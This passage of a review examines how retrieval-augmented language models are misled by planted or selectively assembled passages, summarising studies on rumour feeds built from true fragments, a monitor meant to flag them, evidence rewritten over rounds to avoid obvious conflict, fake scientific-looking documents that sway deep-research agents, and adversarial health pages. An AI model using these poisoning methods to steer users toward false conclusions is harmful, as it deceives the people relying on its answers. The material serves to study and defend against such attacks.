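This result is stronger evidence about the particular judge than about review in general. One model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, did all the judging, and it had itself accepted 76.8% of the targets as an ordinary reader. A stronger judge might do better, as might one that had to reach its own verdict before seeing the reports.

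### Removing the most influential post

If a model reaches its conclusion by joining fragments, removing the right fragment should break the chain. To find that fragment, Hu, He and colleagues measured how far each post moved the model when it read that post alone. They started from the probability *p* that the model gives to the answer "true" and converted it into a belief margin:

*m* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

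The margin is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and about 2.2 when *p* is 0.9. A post's pull is the change that it causes on its own:

pull = *m*(this post alone) − *m*(no posts)

Suppose a model gives the claim about Merabet a probability of 0.2 with no posts, and 0.5 after reading only the post that places him at the scene. Its margin rises from −1.39 to 0, so the post's pull is 1.39.

The experiment used six open-weight models and 223 misleading feeds about 37 claims. For each feed, the researchers deleted the post with the strongest pull and, in a separate trial, a random other post. Deleting the strongest post changed the verdict from true to false in 15.5% of feeds on average, compared with 4.8% for a random post.

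Both percentages include feeds the model had rejected from the start, which had no acceptance to reverse. The models initially accepted 59.5% of the feeds on average. Among those, deleting the strongest post reversed about 26% of verdicts, and deleting a random one reversed about 8%.

The gap between the two deletions is causal evidence that a post with a strong effect on its own also affects how the model judges the whole feed. But in roughly three-quarters of the cases where the model had accepted the claim, it still accepted it after the most influential post was removed. The impression usually came from several posts, and no single one was necessary. These results describe successful attacks, because the researchers had chosen feeds that misled another model.

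Hu, He and colleagues also moved the strongest posts into 349 feeds of ordinary reports about the same events. Belief in the claims hardly changed. The margin rose by an average of 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. They conclude that a fragment's influence depends on the narrative around it. A simpler possible explanation is that many of the posts had little to do with the claim in question, since the ordinary feeds covered 251 claims while the transplanted posts came from feeds about 37.

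### Valid evidence leaves the same traces

Variation in how much individual posts changed the model's belief in a claim looked at first like a possible warning sign of a misleading feed. In misleading feeds, some posts changed the belief a lot and others hardly at all, whereas posts in ordinary reporting had more even effects. The spread of these effects separated the two kinds of feed with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the model's overall belief in the claim and 0.5 for guessing.

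But good evidence could produce the same spread. This is hard to test with real events, because people can disagree about what a set of tweets establishes. Hu, He and colleagues therefore built small artificial worlds in which software can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. Each world contains entities joined by a relation such as "happened before" or "is inside". A set of fragments establishes that one event came before another only if it contains an unbroken chain from the first to the second.

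For example, suppose one fragment reports that a gate closed before an alarm sounded, and another that the alarm sounded before an evacuation. Together they establish that the gate closed before the evacuation. If the second fragment instead reports that the gate closed before the evacuation, the pair doesn't establish whether the alarm or the evacuation came first. Both pairs are true and concern the same three events, but only the first pair determines their full order.

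The researchers used the same software to write feeds whose claims did follow from the fragments. Three models read 48 of these feeds and accepted the claims in 96.3% to 100% of readings, including claims that required several steps. The spread of the pulls was as large as in the misleading feeds, or larger. When the researchers used this spread to tell misleading feeds from supported ones, the AUROC was 0.28, 0.41 and 0.51 for the three models. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the supported feeds tended to have the larger spread.

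The researchers set a threshold for influence that only 10% of feeds made of short, plain fragments would exceed. Between 73% and 100% of the misleading feeds exceeded it, depending on the model, but so did 81% to 100% of the supported ones. A decisive report and a misleading hint both stand out from the posts around them, so an operator can't distinguish them by influence alone.

The high acceptance of supported claims also shows why forbidding models to connect passages would be a poor remedy. It would prevent the mistake about Merabet, but it would also block conclusions that properly follow from several sources, and drawing those is one of the main reasons to retrieve more than one passage.

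### The Grounded Monitor

The researchers' own defence, the Grounded Monitor, checks whether any single post would establish the claim if the post were accurate. A language model reads each post and labels it as establishing the claim, merely suggesting it, counting against it or irrelevant. The monitor then calculates a score called salience, which measures how strongly the feed as a whole promotes the claim:

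salience = (establishing posts + suggestive posts − contrary posts) / (half the number of posts, rounded up)

Scores above 1 count as 1, and negative scores count as 0. The alarm goes off if salience is at least 0.5 and no post establishes the claim. In the Ardenol example, both passages suggest that the drug works in adults, but neither establishes it. The formula gives 2/1, which counts as 1, so the alarm would go off.

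The alarm went off for 144 of 158 misleading feeds (91.1%) and for 7 of 158 comparison feeds (4.4%). The comparison was easy because each comparison feed contained random posts about the same event in chronological order, few of which were relevant to the claim. A harder comparison uses feeds that the same software composed to promote 80 claims journalists had labelled true.

| Feed | Average salience | Feeds with a post that establishes the claim | Alarm rate |
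|---|---|---|---|
| Composed to promote a rumour | 0.900 | 6.3% | 91.1% |
| Random posts, same rumour | 0.090 | Not reported | 4.4% |
| Composed to promote a true claim | 0.889 | 38.8% | Not reported |

The monitor found direct support in only 38.8% of the feeds for true claims. The other 49 feeds promoted their claims without a post that the monitor classed as sufficient support. If it raised an alarm for these feeds as often as it did for unsupported rumours, it would do so for about 60% of the true claims. The 4.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the monitor would raise an alarm about a true conclusion that somebody had argued for.

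Some of those alarms would be justified, though, because a feed can promote a true claim without establishing it. The monitor checks faithfulness, but the researchers' score for final decisions mostly measures correctness. They counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumour, whatever the posts supported. A careful reader who abstained on a true claim because the evidence was thin would therefore lose a point.

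With the monitor's warnings, this accuracy score rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points across four models. With fictional names and newly written feeds, it rose by 5.6 to 13.7 points. The models also received a new option, "uncertain", which the warning recommended for claims with only suggestive support, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the monitor's judgement and how much from the option to abstain.

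Because 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, a system that rejected every claim would score 66.4%. With the monitor's help, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% with fictional names, and all four scored lower with real names. The monitor made the models much less likely to accept rumours, but the best score was only about ten points higher than rejecting every claim would achieve.

The monitor's strict definition of support is another weakness. It checks posts one at a time and does not combine them in several steps, so it would label both fragments about the gate and the alarm as merely suggestive. It would also flag the passages about Bob's birthplace in *Sufficient Context*, which answer the question only when combined.

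Hu, He and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that it matters less for claims about a single fact, such as a death toll. Such claims made up 75.9% of the rumours and 90.0% of the true claims in their sample. Even for such facts, the monitor found direct support in only 40.3% of the feeds for true claims. They suggest that a fuller version could list the premises a conclusion needs, link each to a post, and check the steps between them.

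### A rumour need not be false

Readers could misunderstand the main results if they assume that every rumour is false. Zubiaga and colleagues, who built the original collection, define a rumour as information that is unverified when it circulates. It may turn out to be true, false or partly false, or never be settled. Journalists followed the events and later labelled each story as true, false or unverified.

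The 1,090 targets combine false and unverified stories. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) gives the number of conversations with each label, and for the six events these add up to 402 false and 688 unverified. The journalists therefore could not settle nearly two-thirds of the targets, including 266 of the 274 for Ferguson. One of the Ferguson targets was the claim that the police were running a smear campaign against Michael Brown, the teenager whom an officer had shot. That is a claim about motive, and a model that accepts it may have reached a conclusion that its evidence does not support but that is not false.

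The labels are open to dispute. When one of the three researchers labelled the rumours without the journalists' expertise, the labels matched the journalists' for only 60–65% of stories in the five largest events. The January paper marks all six of its worked examples as untrue, whereas the November paper describes the same claims only as rumours. One of these claims was that the Ottawa gunman had converted to Islam. The feed included reports that he had, so accepting the claim took little inference.

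The acceptance rates therefore measure how often models treat an unproven claim as supported, not how often true fragments lead them to believe a falsehood. In *VisualMontage*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to authentic images and avoided this problem by choosing claims that the source videos contradicted. On average, 12 newer models accepted these claims in 62% to 69% of trials, compared with under 10% when they saw ordinary samples of frames from the same videos.

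### From a feed to a RAG system

The researchers asked each model about a specific claim and scored only that answer. Neither text study reports how often the model had already reached the claim in its own summary of the feed. This matters for RAG because users don't always ask about the claim directly. A user might ask whether Merabet was the first victim, as the researchers did, but if the user asks only what happened to him, the answer might never mention the order of the deaths.

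The two papers also describe the question differently. In the January paper, the researchers ask whether the model believes the claim, while in the November paper they ask whether the feed supports it. A model could reasonably answer no to the first and yes to the second, for example if it had learned in training that the gunmen killed others before Merabet but thought the posts suggested he was killed first.

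The models also read every post in the simulated social-media feed, in the order the attack software chose. A retriever would set its own order and might leave out some fragments.

Two results suggest the attack might still work despite such losses. Leaving out the ordering step lowered its success rate by only 7.3 percentage points on the *Charlie Hebdo* claims, and deleting a random post reversed only about 8% of acceptances. But a retriever that returns five passages might drop several fragments at once, and the experiments don't show what would happen then.

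Passages that aren't misleading would also compete for the free places. In MisleadQA, adding the passage that directly answered the question nearly eliminated the effect of a true but out-of-scope passage. A report that the gunmen killed a maintenance worker on their way in might similarly counter the claim about Merabet, since it gives the order of deaths that the seven posts leave out. Neither text study tested adding such a report to a misleading feed.

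## Why do models accept misleading passages, and does more reasoning help?

Models accept misleading passages largely because they tend to follow the text in the prompt, even when it contradicts what they learned in training. Experiments demonstrate this tendency well, but the evidence for other proposed causes is weaker. Reasoning, larger models and further searching each reduce errors in some tests but not in others. Most of these tests used fabricated text, so they provide only indirect evidence about attacks that use true statements.

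### Following the supplied text

Models usually do well to follow the supplied text, because retrieval exists to give them information they lack. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to predict news events. The model answered 86–94% of questions correctly when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26–33% when they did not. A model that learned to distrust its passages would lose much of this benefit.

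The same policy fails when the passages are wrong. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models. They kept only questions that all five models reliably answered correctly unaided, then added a fabricated document supporting a wrong answer. On most of the question sets, the models chose the document's answer more than half the time. Lack of knowledge can't explain these errors, so the preference for supplied text is among the best-demonstrated findings in this field.

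The exception to this preference was FaithEval, an older question set whose documents contradict common sense, where the models mostly kept their own answers. Luo and colleagues also had the models rate how plausible each fabricated document was. The models nearly always pointed out the conflict with what they knew when a task relied on one of the least plausible documents, but did so only about a quarter of the time with the most plausible ones. True but misleading text would presumably be among the hardest to question, although the study did not include any.

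How well a model knows a fact also seems to matter. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that models are more likely to follow documents about obscure subjects than documents about famous ones. Fame was measured by Wikipedia page views, a rough proxy for how often a subject appeared in training. The link is a correlation, but it fits the other results.

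### Relevance and signs of reliability

Models may also accept misleading passages because they give more weight to a passage's relevance than to its reliability. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people find important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

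Later models respond to signs of reliability. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that 13 models ranked sources by credibility very consistently when two sources disagreed, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), software agents that search the web and write reports adopted a false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the fabricated document looked like a scientific paper, and in 37.5% when it looked like a social-media post.

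The 2024 finding is therefore too simple to describe current models, which respond to some signs of reliability. But an attacker can fake these signs by imitating the format of a paper or repeating a claim in several places.

The order of the evidence also matters. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and found a consistent bias towards earlier evidence, similar to the order effect for false passages in MisleadQA. But search rank made little difference to the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested, which adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when fabricated documents were at the front of the search results and 64.5% when they were at the back. An agent that reads many results and takes notes may lose track of their original order.

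### The RAGuard study

The RAGuard dataset tests models on misleading text that people wrote for their own purposes. To build it, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, about half of them true, with verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. They left out claims with intermediate verdicts. They then searched Reddit for posts about each claim and collected 16,331 documents.

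GPT-4 read each document and judged the claim from it. A document counted as supporting if this judgment matched PolitiFact's verdict and as misleading if it didn't. This gave 2,685 supporting documents, 1,812 misleading ones and 11,834 that GPT-4 considered unrelated to the claim. The documents are posts that contain facts, opinions and errors. Zeng and colleagues believe that the misleading posts rarely contain explicit falsehoods, but they did not fact-check each post.

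Eight models released between 2023 and 2025 then labelled the claims true or false, so guessing would score about 50%. The prompt warned them that the documents might be irrelevant or incorrect.

| Model | No documents | One retrieved | Five retrieved | Misleading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 56.87% | 52.68% | 49.74% | 44.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.50% | 59.40% | 61.37% | 36.81% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.97% | 59.14% | 58.91% | 26.88% |
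| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.06% | 56.68% | 57.59% | 30.57% |
| GPT-4o | 67.33% | 64.80% | 65.90% | 45.97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.51% | 70.09% | 68.58% | 35.98% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.98% | 66.88% | 57.81% | 38.25% |
| o4-mini | 63.67% | 62.76% | 63.14% | 33.39% |
| Average | 65.0% | 61.6% | 60.4% | 36.5% |

Every model was most accurate with no documents. Ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points with one document and 4.6 with five. With only misleading documents, average accuracy fell to 36.5%, well below chance, so the documents were leading the models to the wrong verdict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy without documents and the largest drop in percentage points, which suggests that good background knowledge gave it little protection.

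The retriever returned at least one misleading document for 21.3% of claims when it supplied one document and for 44.8% when it supplied five. But supplying five documents instead of one lowered accuracy for only four of the eight models and raised it for the other four, perhaps because a larger set can also contain more useful posts.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of RAGuard on newer models. Luo and colleagues found that more recent models still follow wrong documents, but they used fabricated documents, so their results are not comparable with RAGuard's.

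### Opinions and dates

Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons for the errors. First, models treat opinion as fact. In one case, a model used a Reddit user's frustrated question about whether it was normal to pay so much tax as support for a claim about a tax rise. Second, models rely on surface details and miss differences in date or context. For instance, a model given accurate figures from 2024 judged a true claim about job growth in the 2000s to be false.

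The evidence that models mistake opinion for fact consists of examples. The researchers did not count how often this happened or test whether rewriting the opinions in a post changed the model's answer, so this explanation remains a conjecture. There is better evidence that models miss differences in date and place, because the models in MisleadQA often failed to recognise out-of-scope passages.

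### Is the RAGuard result circular?

RAGuard's main weakness is that it labels a document "misleading" if the document led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, so low accuracy on these documents partly reflects how they were chosen. The labelling prompt also asked GPT-4 whether it agreed with the claim based on the document, counting even indirect support. The label may often mean only that a document supported the wrong verdict, whether or not GPT-4 would have believed it in normal use.

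In reply, Zeng and colleagues had two other models relabel a subset of the documents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the supporting and misleading labels, GPT-4 had a kappa of 0.789 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.650 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o also had the highest accuracy of the eight models on the misleading documents, which would be surprising if those documents exploited faults specific to GPT-4.

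This is a good answer to the objection that the labels reflect one model's quirks, but the test is still circular, because if several models read the posts alike, posts chosen for misleading one will tend to mislead the rest. The 36.5% therefore applies only once a system has retrieved text that models find misleading, and it doesn't measure how often that happens. Also, only 788 of the claims had a misleading document, and if those claims were harder than average, their difficulty explains part of the fall.

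The results for ordinary retrieval don't have this problem, because the retriever ignored the labels, but they do depend on a collection made up entirely of Reddit posts. Retrieval can greatly improve political fact-checking if the sources are good. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), standard models without retrieval scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4o reached 0.90 with nine curated passages.

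### The human comparison and Corrective RAG

Zeng and colleagues also asked four people to judge 64 of the claims, first from memory and then with one document each. Two had PhD-level expertise in related fields, and two knew only the basics of politics. The documents improved the non-experts' judgments and made little difference to the experts', but they made the models' judgments worse.

This comparison is suggestive at best. It involved very few people, and 36 of the documents were supporting while only 20 were misleading, so a person who believed every document could have improved. The selection also favoured people, because the misleading documents were chosen for having misled a language model, not for misleading humans.

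Zeng and colleagues then tried Corrective RAG, an existing method for handling poor retrieval. A small model scores each document's relevance, and the system searches the web for more documents when the model's confidence is low. With Llama 2 as the generator, accuracy fell from 50.57% without documents to 37.24% with Corrective RAG. The web search ran in 70.1% of cases, but they say it often added noise because general sources such as Wikipedia rarely settle detailed political claims.

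Checking documents for relevance is a poor defence, since a misleading post can be highly relevant. But the experiment compared Corrective RAG only with no retrieval. Without a score for Llama 2 using the same documents and no defence, we can't tell whether Corrective RAG made the answers worse or just failed to correct them. Llama 2's accuracy was also close to chance to begin with.

### Evidence revised to avoid open conflict

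If models reject text that conflicts with their internal knowledge, an attacker would do better with evidence that avoids any obvious conflict. Wan, Wu and colleagues tested this in *The Facade of Truth* (January 2026) with MisBelief, a set of 4,800 false claims based on real news articles. All the supporting evidence was fabricated, and language models revised it over several rounds to remove conflicts with well-known facts while keeping the misleading story.

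The tested models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table shows average ratings for the subtlest third of the claims.

| Model | No evidence | First drafts | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
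| Qwen-Turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-Turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

First drafts barely changed the ratings and sometimes lowered them, but the revised evidence raised them by 1.3 to 2.0 points. Wan, Wu and colleagues report an average increase of 93.0%, but this percentage makes the change look larger than it is because the scale starts at 1. For example, GPT-5's rating doubled by rising only about half the length of the scale. The revised evidence also changed 29% of the suggestions GPT-5 gave when asked for advice.

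The experiment shows that the quality of the evidence matters a great deal, though the revisions may have improved its style as well as removed conflicts. Some of the rise in belief may be reasonable, since human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, and a reader who can't check a news story should usually think it more likely to be true after seeing credible support.

### Misled forecasters

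Sarfati and colleagues obtained a similar result in July 2026 with the forecasting model. For each of 489 questions, they added one misleading article, fabricated by Claude Sonnet, to the real articles in the prompt. The model adopted the misleading evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, adopted it without mentioning it on 2.5%, and discussed it but did not adopt it on 14.7%.

When the model openly cites its source, a reader can catch the error, but only by checking that source. The model's reasoning was less informative about the effect of genuine articles. In 460 cases, removing a genuine article changed the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those cases (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs.

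### Does reasoning reduce susceptibility?

Some results suggest that reasoning helps. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested models on text that disagreed with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones under most kinds of conflict, but when the conflict was in the text, DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes lost more accuracy with its thinking mode on than with it off.

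The RAGuard results are mixed on whether reasoning helps. With five retrieved documents, one of the two reasoning models, o4-mini, lost the least accuracy of all the models (0.5 points), while the other, DeepSeek R1, lost the most (12.2 points). When they received only misleading documents, both lost a little under half of their accuracy, much like the other models.

MisBelief offers a cleaner comparison because Wan, Wu and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model. Qwen-Turbo's average belief in the subtlest claims rose to 4.05 with reasoning and to 3.36 without it. The researchers conjecture that reasoning models give more weight to a coherent argument than to agreement with outside facts, but the comparison covers only one model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found neither harm nor benefit from reasoning when it added an irrelevant passage to questions from a graduate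 economics exam. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode, though the data don't rule out a modest difference either way.

Reasoning probably helps when the prompt contains something that exposes the error, which would explain the mixed results. A model can check text against a knowledge graph that contradicts it, but all the evidence in MisBelief supported the false claim. Reasoning about such evidence may only produce a better argument for the wrong conclusion. This may also be why step-by-step reasoning made two small models slightly more likely to accept unsupported claims when they read the feeds of true fragments.

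Another part of the MisBelief study fits this explanation. Before the models read the evidence, a separate model warned them what the evidence was meant to make them believe. With GPT-4.1 writing the warnings, Qwen-Turbo's rating with reasoning on fell from 4.05 to 2.71, the lowest of the four models in that test. But because all the evidence was fabricated, the test can't show whether the model would also have rejected good evidence after a warning. Testing the explanation directly would require switching one model's reasoning on and off, with and without a passage that contradicts the misleading ones.

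Reasoning may also come too late to change the answer. In a test with no planted articles, Sarfati and colleagues made a larger forecasting model answer immediately. On 67% of questions, its immediate answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and corrected just 4% of wrong immediate answers.

Jeripity Venkata found that models can write nearly the same reasoning for opposite answers. In one case, a document described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same three facts about his life under two different instructions, but partly accepted the document's description under one and rejected it under the other. Across 71 such pairs, the similarity of the reasoning averaged 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the answers agreed and 0.140 for unrelated questions. This suggests that the reasoning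 often lists relevant facts without explaining the model's choice, although similarity scores can miss a single decisive sentence.

Models may also reason less when the prompt contains more material. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that irrelevant context made reasoning models write significantly shorter reasoning. They disproportionately shortened the part after the first candidate answer, where they would normally check their work. This might explain why reasoning gives so little protection in RAG, but the link to misleading passages is untested.

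A model may detect a conflict without telling the user. In the multiple-choice tests by Luo and colleagues, only about a third of answers mentioned the conflict. The reasoning of Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models mentioned it substantially more often, but many chat products hide that reasoning. All five models kept the correct answer more often when they mentioned the conflict to the user. This does not prove that detecting the conflict helped them resist the misleading passage, since a model that has learned a fact well may be more likely both to detect the conflict and to keep the correct answer.

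### Are larger or stronger models safer?

Larger models know more, which should help them reject false passages about familiar subjects. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* found that larger models within a family generally handled conflicting evidence better. Among the newer models Luo and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often, but Gemini 3.5 Flash was closer to the open-weight models.

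*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Each question came with three passages, and the false ones were fabricated. The table shows how often each model failed on a question that it had answered correctly without passages.

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
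| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o seems to have done better when the evidence set contained some correct passages, but not when it contained none. The study began with only 100 questions, so even the 12-point gap with two false passages could be due to chance. Both models also lost many answers with no false passages, which suggests that the supposedly clean passages were often unhelpful. Ignoring these losses would make the effect of three false passages look three or four times as large as it was.

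Wan, Wu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that larger models can be more susceptible, because Qwen2.5 72B gave false claims higher ratings than the 32B version. But the larger model also rated the claims higher before seeing the evidence. On the subtlest claims, the evidence raised its rating by 1.29 points, less than the 1.79 points for the smaller model. MisleadQA supports their view somewhat better, since the largest Qwen3 model tested there followed out-of-scope passages more often than the smallest.

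A larger model size therefore seems to help mainly when the model has learned facts that contradict the passage. It may help much less with questions about recent events, private documents or obscure subjects, which RAG is often used to answer.

### Does more searching help?

A system that keeps searching has more chances to find both a misleading passage and the evidence against it. Zhu and colleagues studied this in July 2026 with deep-research systems, which are agents that plan an investigation, run many searches and write a long report. They used 100 research tasks and mixed fabricated documents into the ordinary search results. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

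No report did so without planted documents. One fabricated document raised the average failure rate to 54.7%, and three raised it only slightly further, to 61.0%. The next table gives the rates with three fabricated documents for two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. The index measures general model capability, and higher is better.

| Model | Capability index | DeerFlow | WebThinker |
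|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | 22 | 76% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34 | 60% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44 | 65% | 60% |

The strongest model was not the safest in either system. Google's Gemini Deep Research, tested separately, adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports under similar conditions. It was much more sensitive to the apparent source, and its rate fell to 8% when the documents seemed to come from low-authority institutions.

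The agents' models could recognise these documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools, including all three in the table, all classified it as misleading. The same models often adopted the false conclusion when asked to write a report. A model may check a document carefully when asked to verify it, yet treat it as ordinary material when working on something else.

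The best evidence that further research helps comes from varying when the fabricated documents arrive. Agents failed 40.5% of the time on average when the documents were present from the start, and 85.5% of the time when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. WebThinker failed much less often than DeerFlow in the early condition (27.7% against 53.3%) but slightly more often in the late one (87.7% against 83.3%), so its early advantage probably came from later research that displaced or contradicted the false documents.

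Checking the finished report was less dependable. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent verify each report from DeerFlow claim by claim, using further searches. The three models adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports without this check and in 20–58% with it. When the models were instead instructed to verify evidence during the research, they adopted it in 37–57% of reports. Combining the two measures worked best for two of the models, but for Intern-S1-Pro the rate was 62%, higher than with either measure alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the original one, so it could retrieve the fabricated documents again and take them as confirmation.

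## How do misled answers become harmful?

A misled answer usually causes harm only when someone acts on it. Most experiments on RAG measure how often a system gives wrong answers, but not how often those answers harm anyone. Researchers also use "harm" to mean several different outcomes.

In the Ardenol example, a reader could wrongly believe that the drug works in adults without making the harmful decision to give up another medicine. Few studies measure even whether readers' beliefs change, though the students who read slanted passages about vegetarianism did change their views.

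An answer is unsafe if it breaks the provider's safety rules, for example by giving instructions for writing malware. An unsafe answer can be correct and faithful to the retrieved passages, and the victim is often someone other than the user.

An answer can also be too vague to use. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that planted text can make a system write fluent, relevant answers that never settle the question. A user who gets such an answer about Ardenol will probably assume the research is unclear rather than suspect interference.

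### A test on health questions

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, tested how retrieved text changes medical answers. They used 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on other health topics, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Each has a yes-or-no answer based on medical evidence. The models received one of three kinds of document:

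- Helpful documents are pages by human authors that agree with the medical evidence. Human assessors had rated them as correct, credible and useful.
- Harmful documents are also pages by human authors, but they contradict the evidence.
- Adversarial documents are texts that a language model generated to support the wrong answer. Some reword a harmful page, some reverse the facts in a helpful one, and the rest are new.

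The researchers also varied what the user seemed to believe. For example, Dupixent treats eczema. In the consistent wording, the user has heard this from a doctor and asks how the drug works. In the neutral wording, the user asks whether the drug treats eczema. In the inconsistent wording, the user has heard that it does, doesn't believe it, and asks the system to agree.

The six models tested were GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Phi-4, Llama 3 8B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each answer took the right side. A second model's judgments agreed closely with Gemini's, with a kappa of 0.90 on the COVID-19 questions and 0.82 on the others. The table shows the six models' average share of correct answers to neutrally worded questions.

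| Document supplied | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 89% |
| Helpful | 96% | 93% |
| Harmful | 37% | 67% |
| Adversarial, harmful page reworded | 57–58% | 77–80% |
| Adversarial, facts in a helpful page reversed | 33% | 75% |
| Adversarial, newly written | 2–20% | 21–55% |

On general health questions, one helpful page raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and one harmful page halved it. The models differed little. With a harmful page, accuracy ranged from 33.7% for the DeepSeek model to 43.4% for GPT-5. With the most effective kind of new text, no model got more than 4.4% right.

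Harmful pages misled the models less often after they were reworded. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the reworded texts inherit the limitations of the original pages, but this can't fully explain why they were less misleading than the originals. Perhaps the language model softened some claims as it reworded them.

The models resisted misleading text much better on COVID-19 than on other subjects. The researchers think that developers trained them more carefully on COVID-19 because it had attracted so much misinformation. The documents also differed, since the COVID-19 pages were news articles from early in the pandemic and the others came from a general crawl of the web. But the most effective new text, which did not draw on any of those pages, also worked less well on COVID-19, where the models gave correct answers 21% of the time, compared with 2% on the other subjects. This suggests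 that much of the difference came from what the models had learned.

These percentages come from only 49 questions, so they are less precise than they look. The published margins of error treat 229 documents about the same 27 questions as independent, so the true margins are probably wider.

### When the user already believes the wrong answer

A user who starts with a false belief is more likely to have it confirmed. Without any document, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the general health questions correctly in the consistent wording, 88.9% in the neutral wording and 66.7% in the inconsistent wording. The difference between the highest and lowest scores amounts to seven of the 27 questions. With a harmful page, accuracy fell to 50.9%, 37.7% and 32.6%, respectively. A helpful page raised accuracy in the inconsistent wording to 93.0%.

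Amirshahi and colleagues report that this order holds across models and question sets, but their results include exceptions. When GPT-5 read a helpful page about COVID-19, it answered correctly 86.0% of the time with the consistent wording and 95.8% with the inconsistent wording.

### How much correct evidence is enough?

One correct page does not fully protect the answer. Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a helpful page alongside the most misleading kind of new text, using general health questions in the consistent wording. Accuracy rose from 1.7% without the helpful page to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second. This small advantage for the second position differs from the result in MisleadQA, where the models favoured the first of two conflicting passages.

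The ratio of helpful to misleading passages made a much larger difference. With eight helpful passages and two misleading ones, GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly. With eight of the most misleading passages and two helpful ones, it answered only 4.35% of the general health questions correctly, even in the consistent wording. The majority passages always came first in the prompt, so position may explain part of the difference, though the test with pairs suggests only a small part.

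The researchers also used a standard reranker to choose ten passages from all the documents together. More than 90% of the chosen passages were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered 13.0% of the neutral general health questions and 24.9% of the COVID-19 ones correctly. But the collection contained six adversarial documents for every helpful one, so they made up 77–79% of it even before reranking. The result therefore applies to a collection that attackers have already flooded and is a poor guide to ordinary web search.

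### What the health study implies for true text

Both the harmful and the adversarial documents support the wrong medical answer, so the study tests false content, not accurate statements about the wrong patients or a selection of trials that omits the unfavourable ones. In MisleadQA, a plain out-of-scope passage on its own misled models less than half as often as a false one, and true text about health might show a similar gap. The medical study does show that models follow a single page on medical questions, where one might expect developers to have trained them most carefully. An attacker could exploit this with true text, but the size of the effect is unknown.

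The study also measures wrong answers rather than injuries, and no one in the experiment chose a treatment after reading the answers. It counts a wrong answer about duct tape for warts the same as one about a COVID-19 treatment, although the second could do far more harm.

### Unsafe answers from safe documents

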